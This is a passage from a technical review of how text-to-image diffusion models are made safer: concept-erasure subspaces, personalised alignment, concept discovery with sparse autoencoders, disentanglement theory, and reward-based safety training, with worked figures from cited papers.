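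Cov(S; U) = average over S of ‖Uᵀe‖² / ‖e‖²

For instance, if the subspace is the horizontal axis, it covers 9/25, or 36%, of the vector (3, 4). Park and colleagues compare the category they left out, c, with the six they used:

held-out transfer ratio = Cov(terms in c; U) / Cov(terms in the other six; U)

Coverage of the category omitted from the list was far lower than coverage of the other six, and increasing k did not close the gap. A ratio close to 1 would have meant that the omission hardly mattered.

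The ratio probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. U is fitted to the 180 terms in the denominator, and a subspace nearly always covers the vectors it was fitted to better than new ones. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if the new terms came from the same six categories. A fairer comparison would also include terms from those six categories that were held out when fitting U.

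But two other measurements support the main finding. Park and colleagues fitted a separate subspace to each category and measured the overlap between pairs, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Unsafe categories averaged 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds, their example of a coherent family. In this embedding space, "hate" and "self-harm" seem to have little more in common than two arbitrary subjects.

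Even within a category, the result depends on the choice of terms. Subspaces built from two separate samples of 10 terms from the same unsafe category had an average overlap of 0.563, compared with 0.618 for harmless categories. Two developers who each wrote ten reasonable terms for "violence" would therefore remove noticeably different things.

### What a longer list costs

The obvious response is to list more terms and remove more directions. How many directions this takes depends on how widely the terms are spread, which Park and colleagues measure by effective rank:

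effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along the jth direction. The effective rank is 10 if the total is spread evenly over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. Park and colleagues report an effective rank of about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together.

The second figure is only rough, because seven categories with an effective rank of 22 could total at most about 160 by this formula. Both numbers also depend on the length of the list. Park and colleagues subtract the average vector, so 30 terms can span at most 29 directions, and an effective rank of 22 means that most new terms add a direction of their own. Removing 160 to 187 directions would remove between a fifth and a quarter of the 768 dimensions.

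Some of those dimensions also carry harmless meanings. To see which harmless concepts are most at risk, Park and colleagues used safety-adjacent terms, which are harmless but close in meaning to unsafe ones. These covered combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery, with 30 terms for each. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones, such as "river" and "sandwich", and tested it on terms it had not seen. It flagged 94.5% of the unsafe terms, 3.4% of the ordinary ones, and 27.0% of the safety-adjacent ones.

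Better training might not fix all of these errors. The researchers list "bleeding" as unsafe under self-harm but harmless under medical emergencies, and "skinning" as unsafe under shocking images but harmless under butchery. A classifier that receives only the word can't distinguish the two uses, so it will get one of them wrong.

Removing the unsafe directions also affects the same harmless terms. Park and colleagues projected these directions out of every embedding and measured how much each embedding changed, including how many of its ten nearest neighbours it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then ordinary ones. Removing more directions damaged the safety-adjacent terms further and began to affect ordinary ones too. The patterns were similar with two other text encoders, T5 and the larger version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion XL.

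This analysis probably overstates the damage SAFREE does in practice. SAFREE projects only the words that seem to pull a prompt towards the unsafe subspace, while Park and colleagues projected everything. They also measured changes in embeddings, and modest changes may not be visible in the picture. Still, a longer list means worse results for people who want pictures of surgery or boxing. Park and colleagues conclude that no single fixed subspace can be both broad enough and selective enough, so their own method chooses corrections for each prompt separately.

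### Why detection carries over better than removal

A simple classifier recognises 94.5% of new unsafe terms, even though a subspace fitted to similar terms covers a new category poorly. This is because detection needs only some feature that unsafe terms share and harmless ones lack, which can be a small part of each term's meaning, while removal has to take out most of that meaning.

Suppose two unsafe terms have the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two harmless terms have (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The first coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, but projecting it out removes only 1/26, or about 4%, of each unsafe vector's squared length, leaving (0, 5) and (0, −5). The two unsafe terms differ only in the second coordinate, and so do the two harmless terms. Removing that coordinate too would reduce all four vectors to zero.

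If real embeddings work like this, a general detector could flag an unsafe concept that nobody listed, but its boundary would be a poor guide to what to remove. Removing the concept might then require a more specific description of it.

The evidence for this is incomplete, because the two tests were not equally hard. The removal test held out a whole category, while the detection test, as Park and colleagues describe it, held out individual terms, so the classifier had presumably seen other terms from the same categories. The results therefore don't show how well the classifier would recognise a category such as self-harm if it had been trained on no terms from it. A simple way to find out would be to train a classifier on six categories and test it on the seventh.

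### Unseen concepts in listed categories

Methods that train the model may generalise further than a projection. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 concepts kept out of the training data. Its method, PSA, adds to the denoiser a small network that adjusts the output to a description of the user. The network was trained on pairs of harmful and harmless images, with simulated users who banned different categories.

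The 21 concepts included a burning cross, an execution by guillotine and decomposing roadkill. The researchers used PSA's strictest profile, which bans all seven of its training categories, and compared it with unmodified Stable Diffusion XL and with SafetyDPO, an earlier method that trains on similar pairs but treats all users alike. Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text, judged whether each image contained unsafe content.

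| Model | Flagged, concepts in training | Flagged, unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| SafetyDPO | 48.5% | 62.1% |
| PSA, strictest profile | 12.4% | 35.2% |

PSA reduced the share of flagged images by 85% for concepts in its training data and by 59% for unseen ones. SafetyDPO reduced it by 42% and 27%. Both methods were therefore roughly two thirds as effective on unseen concepts. This is encouraging, but more than a third of PSA's images of the unseen concepts were still unsafe, even at its strictest setting.

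The test was also fairly easy because each of the seven training categories supplied three of the unseen concepts. The model hadn't trained on "guillotine", for example, but it had trained on other violent concepts. SAGE's suppression of hateful images without any training pairs about hate is a better comparison for a missing category, although blander images may account for part of that result.

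Lei and colleagues also measured how much of the protection came from naming categories. They trained one version of PSA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that received only a user's personal details, such as age and religion, and another that received only the lists of banned and allowed categories. The share of unsafe images fell from 78.5% to 51.2% with the personal details and to 29.4% with the lists. Using both lowered it to 26.6%, so the lists accounted for most of the reduction.

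### Content that nobody asked for or can easily name

Some prompts produce harmful content without asking for it. The "japanese body" prompts described earlier didn't mention nudity, but most of the resulting images showed it. SAFREE looks for suspicious words, so it may find nothing to project in a prompt like this. SLD compares noise predictions while the image is forming, so it can steer away from nudity even when the user never typed the word, as long as a term such as "nudity" is on its list.

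Content that is both unprompted and unexpected is harder to catch. Nobody thinks to list it, and reading users' prompts may not reveal it, since an automatic scorer rated nearly all the I2P prompts harmless. To find it, developers have to examine the generated images or the model's internal activations.

Other content is hard to put into words that an image model can use. Park and colleagues' 30 terms for hate, which include "bigotry", "othering" and "ethnic hatred", all describe attitudes, beliefs or speech rather than objects that could appear in a picture. The three hate concepts that Lei and colleagues kept out of training were all visible things: a burning cross, a yellow star badge and swastika graffiti. A person listing harms may naturally think of abstract terms like "bigotry" rather than the visible things that the model produces.

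More concrete terms help, but they can still be ambiguous. A yellow star can be a Christmas decoration or the badge the Nazis forced Jews to wear, and erasing "yellow star" would affect both. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which relies on concepts stated in text, may miss visual symbolism, metaphor and content whose meaning depends on wider context.

The detectors have similar gaps. Lei and colleagues compared automatic judgements with those of human experts using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. Q16 and NudeNet together scored 0.88 on 700 images from the usual I2P categories. On 300 images from less common categories, such as propaganda and political misinformation, they scored 0.61, while Qwen3-VL scored 0.89. Qwen3-VL also worked from a list of ten categories named in its instructions. A developer who leaves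 propaganda off the list and relies on the older detectors could also miss it in the results.

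## Finding unsafe concepts that are not on the list

Developers can look for unlisted unsafe concepts in the pictures a model produces, the embeddings that control it and the activations inside it. Concept discovery means finding, without starting from their names, concepts that a model can depict. Most of the relevant work comes from research on social bias or on how neural networks represent information. Several methods that look like discovery still need a name, usually supplied through the training prompts, example images or labels.

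### Looking at the pictures

To search a diffusion model's images, developers start with a large set of ordinary prompts. They generate several images for each prompt and have a vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL describe them. They then discard anything specified in the prompt, and group and count what remains. This gives them a ranked list of things the diffusion model adds that weren't in the prompts, without anyone having to guess them beforehand.

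Research on bias has produced systems close to this. In *OpenBias* (2024), a language model reads a set of captions and proposes biases that pictures of them might show. The image generator then makes pictures from the captions, and a model that answers questions about images checks each picture for the proposed biases. The system outputs a list of biases and an estimate of how severe each one is. No person has to list the biases in advance, but the language model proposes them before any pictures exist, so the system never checks for a bias that the language model didn't propose.

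Later work found many such gaps. *MineTheGap* (2025) automatically searches for prompts whose images show strong biases. When it ran OpenBias on 200 of these prompts, the proposal stage ended with only 19 distinct biases. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", its candidates included the type of animal and the basket's material, but it discarded both because the caption already specified them. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias reached 31.1% accuracy on its benchmark, while its own method reached 91.6% when given ten examples. These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference, because both come from developers of competing methods and the *AutoDebias* benchmark includes details such as "sleeve tattoo", which OpenBias was not designed to detect.

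Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, call systems with fixed questions "somewhat closed-set" and start from the finished pictures instead. Their framework, Concept2Concept, generates K images for each of N prompts and runs an object detector that can name things outside a fixed set of labels. For each detected concept c, it calculates how often the concept appears, and for each pair, how often the two appear together:

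P(c) = images containing c / (N · K)

P(c, c′) = images containing both c and c′ / (N · K)

Because the number of pairs grows quickly, the researchers suggest filtering them with standard measures such as lift, which is P(c, c′) divided by P(c) · P(c′). If 30% of images show a woman, 2% show nudity and 1.8% show both, the lift is 0.018/0.006, or 3, meaning that the two appear together three times as often as they would by chance. The framework also measures how much a concept's frequency varies between prompts, which separates concepts the model adds to almost every image from those that only certain prompts trigger.

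Some of the associations it found were harmless mistakes. In a set of synthetic pictures meant to show everyday categories, the prompt for "turnstile" produced photos of a band called Turnstile. Others were stereotypes, such as the wheelchair in almost every picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made of "a person with a disability".

The most serious finding came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of generated images in which people had chosen the better of two pictures. Developers use it to train models that score other image generators. Abdel Magid and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 rows and analysed the preferred images. Labels for women and girls often appeared with labels for nudity, and when the researchers followed these up, they found pornography and child sexual abuse material. The prompts they traced, such as "Japanese redhead woman", contained no request for such material.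 The creators of Pick-a-Pic had already filtered the collection with a list of banned keywords, which could not catch harmful images generated from innocuous prompts. The creators took the collection offline after the researchers reported the problem.

This is good evidence that looking at pictures can find harm that a word list misses, since nobody had to give the detector the word "naked". But the researchers chose which pairs of labels to examine more closely, and nudity was already a known category, even though they found it in an unexpected place. The detector's vocabulary also limits what this method can find. The detector would probably label a Nazi badge as a "star", which would not alert anyone.

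### How many pictures it takes

Rare harms need large samples. If a harm appears in a share p of images, the chance that n independent images all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A harm that appears in 1 of 10,000 images therefore takes about 30,000 images to find. At that rate, a service that generates a million images a day would produce about 100 such images daily. A sample of 10,000, as in the Pick-a-Pic study, has only a 63% chance of containing at least one example, so the material found there was probably much more common.

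A sample of 30,000 images contains three examples of the harm on average, but developers who group similar descriptions may need more to notice a pattern. For a 95% chance of at least five examples, they need about 92,000 images. If the detector wrongly reports the harm in 1 of 1,000 images, the three real examples in the smaller sample will be mixed with about 30 false ones. If it recognises only 80% of real examples, developers need a sample a quarter larger to find the same number.

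The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same prompt are not. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces the harm and the others never do. With one image from each of 30,000 prompts, developers have a 95% chance of finding it. With ten images from each of 3,000 prompts, the total is the same but the chance falls to 26%. When a harm depends on unusual wording, more prompts are better than more images per prompt. Even a large sample doesn't help if the prompts don't resemble what users will ask for.

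An active search, like the one *MineTheGap* runs for biased prompts, could need far fewer pictures than random sampling. But it would need a harm score to guide it, and that score would determine which harms it could find.

### Searching the embedding space

Every picture the model makes from a prompt depends on an embedding, so developers can search the embeddings for ones that lead to harmful pictures. Meng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, built a method for this because a list of unsafe texts can't cover everything a user might type. They begin with the total probability that the model depicts an unsafe concept e:

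Pr(e) = Σ Pr(c) · Pr(e | c) ≤ M

The sum runs over all possible prompts c, and M is the highest value of Pr(e | c) among them. Earlier methods reduce Pr(e | c) only for the prompts they were given. Dark Miner looks for the prompt with the highest Pr(e | c), whatever its wording, and reduces that probability first.

It does this in a loop:

1. It takes a few images from a pool that shows the concept, adds noise to them and adjusts an embedding until the frozen model predicts the noise as accurately as possible. An embedding that helps the model reconstruct pictures of nudity is likely to produce nudity too.
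2. It generates a picture from the new embedding and another from the prompt "a photo". CLIP then measures whether the change from the second picture to the first points in the same direction as the change from the second picture to the pool images.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the method trains the model to respond to the embedding as it responds to "a photo", and starts again. If not, it stops.

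The embedding doesn't have to correspond to any words, which is an advantage over listing phrases. The method can also find several embeddings for the same concept, because each round removes the one it found before.

But developers have to supply the pool of images first. Meng and colleagues suggest using the model to generate it from texts related to the concept, which means developers must already have named the concept. They tested the method on nudity, violence, churches, French horns, Van Gogh's style and crayon drawings, all chosen in advance. Dark Miner helps against adversarial prompts by finding unlisted ways to reach a listed concept, but it cannot discover concepts that are missing from the list.

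Even for a listed concept, the bound guarantees less than it may seem to. If one obscure prompt always produces nudity and the others never do, M is 1 although the total probability of nudity is close to zero. Removing that prompt lowers M a lot but hardly changes what ordinary users see. The stopping rule is also ambiguous, because a search that finds nothing could mean that the concept is gone or that the search missed it.

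Replacing the image pool with a broad classifier such as Q16 might remove the need for a named concept. Developers could reverse the sign in Na and colleagues' method to search for embeddings that make the picture less safe. The search would probably also find many embeddings that merely exploit the classifier's errors, so a person would have to look at the pictures. This idea seems to be untested.

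### Auditing a model against a list

Concept auditing has a similar limitation, although its name suggests an open-ended search. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem for websites where people share customised diffusion models. A site may need to know whether an uploaded model can depict a certain celebrity or cartoon character, but the uploader may not have disclosed the words that trigger that depiction.

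PAIA tests whether a customised model has learned a particular concept without generating any pictures. It adds noise to a small set of reference images of the concept and compares how well the customised model and the original model remove it. If the customised model does much better, it has probably learned the concept. The comparison uses the late denoising steps, when the prompt has less influence, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger words. PAIA was over 90% accurate across 320 models that the researchers customised and 690 from the website Civitai, and it took between 1/40 and 1/18 of the time existing methods needed.

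Yuan and colleagues define the task as checking "a specific concept or a curated set of concepts", so PAIA can't report anything outside that set. It also detects only what customisation has added. A harm that the original model could already depict would make little difference to the comparison. PAIA's speed could still help indirectly, because a site that can check each concept quickly can check a much longer list.

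### Directions in the activations

The remaining place to look is inside the denoiser. Researchers have found that adding a certain vector to the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrowest layer, can make a face smile, and that the same vector works on different pictures. If each concept had a vector like this, developers could list the vectors and check what each one does.

The simplest way to find directions without names is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs only a set of activations and returns a ranked list of the directions along which they vary most. Someone then has to add each direction to the activations, generate pictures and work out what has changed.

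Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, warn that such methods are likely to miss some concepts, "especially those related to fairness and safety". The number of interpretable directions depends on the training data, and there may be no direction for a particular harm.

Part of the reason may be that PCA ranks directions by variance, and rare concepts tend to add little of it. If a concept appears in a share p of pictures and shifts the activations by a distance a along its direction, it adds a variance of p(1 − p)a². An everyday attribute that appears in half of the pictures with a shift of 1 adds 0.25. A harmful concept that appears in 1 of 1,000 pictures adds only about 0.1, even if its shift is ten times as large. PCA would rank the everyday attribute first, and a developer who examined only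 the top directions might never reach the harmful one.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a concept that the user defines. To find the direction for "female", they generate pictures with the prompt "a photo of a female face". They then add noise to the pictures and have the frozen model predict it from the shorter prompt "a photo of a face", with the help of a vector v that they add at the bottleneck. Training adjusts only v, to minimise

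average of ‖noise − ε(z⁺, p⁻, v)‖²

Here z⁺ is the noisy picture from the full prompt and p⁻ is the shortened prompt. The pictures show women, but p⁻ does not mention women, so the error is smallest when v supplies that information.

For safety, the researchers learn a vector for the opposite of a harmful concept, such as "anti-sexual". They generate pictures of "a gorgeous person" while steering away from the word "sexual", then learn the vector that reproduces these pictures without the steering. They do this partly because it is difficult to list all the opposites of "sexual", such as "dressed" or "clothes". The title calls the method "self-discovering" because the model generates its own training pictures, without human labels or an outside classifier, but the researchers still choose the concept.

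### How sparse autoencoders find features

PCA returns at most one direction for each dimension of the activations, and a model can presumably depict many more concepts than that. Sparse autoencoders get around this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, use the common TopK version. For an activation vector x, it calculates

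v = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

z = TopK(v)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line turns x into a longer vector v, with one number for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two vectors b are offsets that the network learns. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. If v is (0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4) and k is 2, then z is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4). The last line rebuilds the activation from the remaining features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the network represents x as a sum of k directions plus an offset.

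Training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second deals with features that have stopped activating and would otherwise be wasted. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) uses a version that trains these inactive features to reconstruct whatever the active ones left out, so that they can learn something new.

Neither term contains the name of a concept, so the network learns whatever features help it rebuild the activations. The developers choose only how many features it has and how many can be active at once. Kim and Ghadiyaram's network for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 3,072 features, four for each dimension of the text embedding, and allows 32 to be active.

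Named concepts can still influence these methods through the training data. Kim and Ghadiyaram train this network on the I2P prompts, which came from a keyword search, so those keywords affect which features the network can learn. Cassano and colleagues' pipeline also begins with prompts that contain the concepts they want to remove.

*SAeUron* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to the denoiser, could remove some concepts that were absent from its autoencoder's training data, but less accurately than those that were present. Developers who want to find unlisted harms should therefore train the autoencoder on a wide range of prompts. But if a harm appears in 1 of 10,000 pictures, a million training pictures will contain only about 100 examples, and the autoencoder may use its features to represent more common things instead.

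### Connecting features to names

A trained autoencoder returns numbered features without labels. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes between two ways of connecting them to concepts. Researchers can start with a feature and identify the concept it represents, for instance by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. They can also start with a concept and search for the features that represent it. Only the first approach can reveal a concept that nobody had in mind. Safety methods mostly use the second, because researchers already know which concepts they want to remove.

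Cassano and colleagues use a score for this that Cywiński and Deja introduced in SAeUron. It compares activations from pictures with the concept c and pictures without it. Let μ(n, c) be the average activation of feature n in the first set and μ(n, ¬c) its average in the second. The score is

score(n, c) = μ(n, c) / Σⱼ μ(j, c) − μ(n, ¬c) / Σⱼ μ(j, ¬c)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sums run over all features, so each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation. If a feature accounts for 6% of the activation in pictures of horses and 0.5% in other pictures, its score for "horse" is 0.055. Researchers calculate the scores separately for each denoising step and keep the highest-scoring features.

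The score requires two labelled sets of pictures for every concept. In the usual benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, the labels come from the prompts, which combine 20 kinds of object with 50 artistic styles. To build a set of pictures showing self-harm, someone must first think of self-harm and then generate or collect examples. The autoencoder may have learned a feature for something nobody has thought of, but that feature can't be found with this score.

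ESSI, from November 2026, makes the search need much less computation. Baker puts the concept's name into a set of prompt templates and generates the pictures with SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The segmentation model SAM 3, prompted with the same name, marks where the concept appears. The method computes the score only inside the marked areas, so the background doesn't affect the ranking. It then trains simple classifiers to separate areas with the concept from areas without it, and searches for the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the accuracy achieved with all features.

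The calculation takes about 2,000 to 9,000 times fewer operations than some alternatives, so developers could look up hundreds of concepts instead of a few. But every lookup uses the concept's name twice, first in the prompts and then in SAM 3. An abstract term such as "othering" would be a poor fit because SAM 3 would have no particular area of the picture to mark.

Concept Steerers goes from names to features even more directly. A user types a description of the concept, and the method passes its text embedding x_C through the autoencoder. It then adds the result to the embedding x of the user's prompt:

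x_new = x + W_dec(λ · z(x_C))

where z(x_C) is the sparse code of the description and a negative λ suppresses the concept. For nudity, the description is a list of nine terms, including "naked", "bare" and "topless". On MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, this reduced the attack success rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 95.7% to 6.0%. Kim and Ghadiyaram stress that they train the autoencoder only once and can then steer any concept without further training. This is a real saving compared with methods that retrain the model for each concept, but the user's description takes the place of a list, and the method never has to find out what the individual features mean.

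Some newer autoencoders use concept names even earlier, during training. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that uses each picture's concept label to give different concepts different patterns of features. Cassano and colleagues describe their earlier method, SAEmnesia, which uses labels to tie each concept to a single feature. These methods use labels because an ordinary sparse autoencoder may spread one concept across many features, which makes the concept hard to remove cleanly. The labels probably help with removal, but they make these autoencoders less suitable for finding unlisted concepts.

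### Comparing generated pictures with real ones

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to finding concepts without naming them first. They looked for concepts that image generators produce too often or too rarely, rather than for harmful ones. They took real photographs with captions, had a generator make a picture from each caption, and passed both sets through DINOv2, an image-recognition network trained without labels. They then used a sparse autoencoder to express DINOv2's outputs as combinations of 32,000 features.

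For each feature k, the researchers compared its average activation in the two sets:

δ(k) = σ(average in generated pictures − average in real pictures)

The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally active in both sets. The researchers counted a concept as exaggerated if its value was above 0.9 and as suppressed if it was below 0.1. In four generator families or versions, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, they found that palm trees and wood textures were exaggerated and that bird feeders and DVDs were suppressed.

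This comparison produces a ranked set of features without using a list of concepts. Each feature comes with example pictures, which a person can look at to name it. In principle, the same procedure could flag blood or nudity that a generator adds to images whose captions don't mention it, as well as kinds of harm that have no established name.

However, this comparison would miss harm that is just as common in the real pictures. The skew in the "japanese body" pictures, for example, was already in the training data. A generator that reproduced it would score about 0.5 on any feature for nudity and so look normal. Developers could compare against a cleaned set of real pictures instead. Such a set may be easier to assemble than a list of harms, but someone would still have to decide which pictures are acceptable.

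### A theoretical limit

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no algorithm can sort a model's knowledge into separate concepts without human input or further assumptions. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position, affects only one part of it.

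The theorem concerns data that depend on two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with the density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, for which

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u

The first line means that every new factor depends on every old one, and the second means that both sets have the same distribution. Either set can therefore describe the same pictures, so a method that uses only pictures can't identify which set is the "real" one.

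Suppose pictures varied only in the amount of blood and the time of day, and both followed independent normal distributions with the same spread. Then (blood + time)/√2 and (blood − time)/√2 would also be independent and normal with that spread, so an algorithm might return either pair. If it returned the second, neither factor would stand for blood alone, and suppressing either one would also change the time of day. The theorem extends this to any independent factors that have a density.

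Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, such as shapes, cars and toys, using six methods meant to disentangle the factors. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good models without labels. These were small models of a different kind from today's sparse autoencoders, so the experiments are weaker evidence about current methods than the theorem is.

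The theorem doesn't rule out discovery in practice because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, real data may have structure that a method can exploit through suitable assumptions. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at once. This seems reasonable for harms, since most pictures contain no blood, for example. In the example above, a picture with blood and nothing else has the factors (1, 0), or about (0.71, 0.71) after mixing. An autoencoder that can use only one feature reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly but loses half of the squared length of (0.71, 0.71), so training tends to favor the unmixed description. If two concepts nearly always appear together, this advantage disappears, and the autoencoder may well merge them.

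Text-to-image models have also learned from captions, which the theorem leaves out. Captions tie many concepts to words, even if nobody chose those words with safety in mind. Discovery can also work when some features mix concepts. Deleting a feature that responds to both wounds and ketchup would be a bad idea, but the pictures that activate it most would still show a reviewer that the model can depict wounds. The theorem still implies that an unlabelled method can't be used to verify its own results, so someone needs labelled examples to find out whether it has missed a concept or merged two.

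### Whether any system works without a list

A limited search of papers from December 2025 onwards found no system that finds unsafe concepts in a text-to-image model without a list. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), on detecting and suppressing risky content in diffusion transformers, may be an exception. In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues still described automatic discovery as future work. ESSI, published four months later, starts from a named concept.

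Most of the parts for such a system seem to exist. Developers could train a sparse autoencoder on a generator's activations for a broad sample of prompts, collect the pictures that activate each feature most strongly, and have a vision-language model describe what each feature's pictures have in common. With 32,000 features and 20 pictures for each, the vision-language model would have to process 640,000 pictures, which is a lot but feasible. Counting unrequested content in the finished pictures would be a separate check, since it doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder learned a separate feature for a concept.

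A fair test would hide a known category, such as self-harm, from everyone who chooses the prompts and settings, and then check whether the system finds it. The system would output thousands of descriptions of things like palm trees, wood textures, wounds and badges. Nearly all would be harmless, and a person or program would still have to pick out the unsafe ones.

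## Deciding which discovered concepts are unsafe

A discovery method might return "wound", "palm tree" and "yellow badge", with a few example pictures for each. An autoencoder's training doesn't distinguish safe concepts from unsafe ones, so people have to decide which are unsafe. They can express that judgement through labelled pictures, a written policy, choices between pictures or personal settings. These options differ in how much people have to specify beforehand.

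### Classifiers and written instructions

Developers can change NudeNet's standard by changing which labels they count, but changing Q16's standard requires a new set of rated photographs. For a vision-language model, developers can write the standard as an instruction and revise it in minutes. But the instruction that Lei and colleagues gave their Qwen3-VL judge only names ten categories, without defining them, and asks whether each is "visually present". A news photograph of a war and a picture that glorifies killing both contain violence, so the instruction does not distinguish between them.

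This judge also flagged 12.5% of the pictures in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Small error rates could explain this, because reporting any one of the ten categories is enough to flag a picture. If the judge wrongly reported each category in 1.3% of harmless pictures, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.987¹⁰, or about 12%, of them.

If the judge flagged discovered features at the same rate, reviewers would have about 4,000 of 32,000 to check. If 32 of the features were unsafe and the judge caught them all, only about 1 in 126 flagged features would be unsafe. Checking the flagged features would still take about an eighth of the work of checking them all. A fuller policy could reduce the false alarms by defining each category and listing exceptions, such as injuries in medical pictures, but Lei and colleagues did not test one.

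### What SafeDiffusion-R1 rewards

A reward model can learn from people's choices between pictures, without category names. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) starts from one such model, HPSv2, a relative of CLIP. On its own, HPSv2 could make safety worse, because it rewards pictures that match their prompts and so tends to give higher scores to pornographic pictures when the prompt is pornographic.

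The researchers therefore add a safety direction. They embed five safe phrases and three unsafe ones, average each group and scale the difference to length 1:

v = (safe average − unsafe average) / ‖safe average − unsafe average‖

If a prompt's embedding t points away from v, so that t · v is negative, they replace it with

t′ = (t + 0.5v) / ‖t + 0.5v‖

The reward for a picture with embedding i is then i · t′. The paper's pseudocode applies the change to every prompt. Suppose v is (1, 0) and t is (−0.6, 0.8), which makes t′ about (−0.12, 0.99). A picture that matches the original prompt exactly now scores 0.87 instead of 1. A picture at (0, 1), which drops the unsafe part and keeps the rest, now scores 0.99 instead of 0.80.

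During training, the model generates 16 pictures for each prompt, and the method compares each picture's reward with the group's average. It makes the denoising steps that led to pictures with above-average rewards more likely. The denoiser still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce a safer picture from an unsafe prompt.

The eight phrases name the unsafe categories. All three unsafe phrases are about sex, including "pornographic material". Some of the safe phrases are general, such as "appropriate image", but others are "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". The training prompts also include an unsafe category. About 1,900 of them describe nudity, and more than 7,100 are harmless prompts about things like object counts and positions.

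Kumar and colleagues present the improvement in other categories as generalisation from nudity, but the safe phrases mention violence, gore and weapons. The table shows the share of images generated from I2P prompts that Q16 flagged, and it includes a version trained without the safe phrases.

| Harm category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With safe phrases | Without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
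| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |
| Average | 48.9% | 18.1% | 33.4% |

Without the safe phrases, the average improvement halved, and harassment and illegal activity ended up slightly worse than in the original model. The words for violence can't explain all of the improvement, because hate and self-harm both fell by about two thirds although no phrase names either. General words such as "wholesome" may cover them, or the model may have become blander. Kumar and colleagues mention another version with "nudity-specific" phrases that also reduced harm broadly, but it is unclear which phrases it used.

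The paper's abstract reports an inappropriate rate of 18.07% and 15 NudeNet detections, compared with 646 for the original model. The 18.07% rate and the 15 detections come from different versions. The version with safe phrases had 31 detections, and the version with 15 detections had the 33.4% average in the last column.

The developers' choice of phrases can also determine whether the model remains useful for ordinary pictures. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the requested objects, colours and positions, the original model scored 42.1% and the main version 47.8%, though the main version had trained on similar prompts. With a more varied set of phrases written by ChatGPT, the score fell to 10.8%.

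Kumar and colleagues tried other rewards on nudity prompts, where the original model had an average unsafe score of 0.99. Penalising pictures for matching an unsafe prompt reduced this to 0.018, but the pictures lost their structure. The reward seems to need to specify what to show as well as what to avoid. A reward based on a safety-tuned CLIP scored 0.246. Subtracting 5 points whenever the vision-language model LLaVA matched a picture to an unsafe description lowered this to 0.151, but LLaVA also had to be given that description, and the score was still far above the steered reward's 0.002.

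### Settings for each user

A single standard will be too strict for some people and too lax for others, so Lei and colleagues' method, PSA, lets each user choose the standard for seven harm categories. Lei and colleagues exclude illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political content from this choice because they consider that these need the same treatment for everyone.

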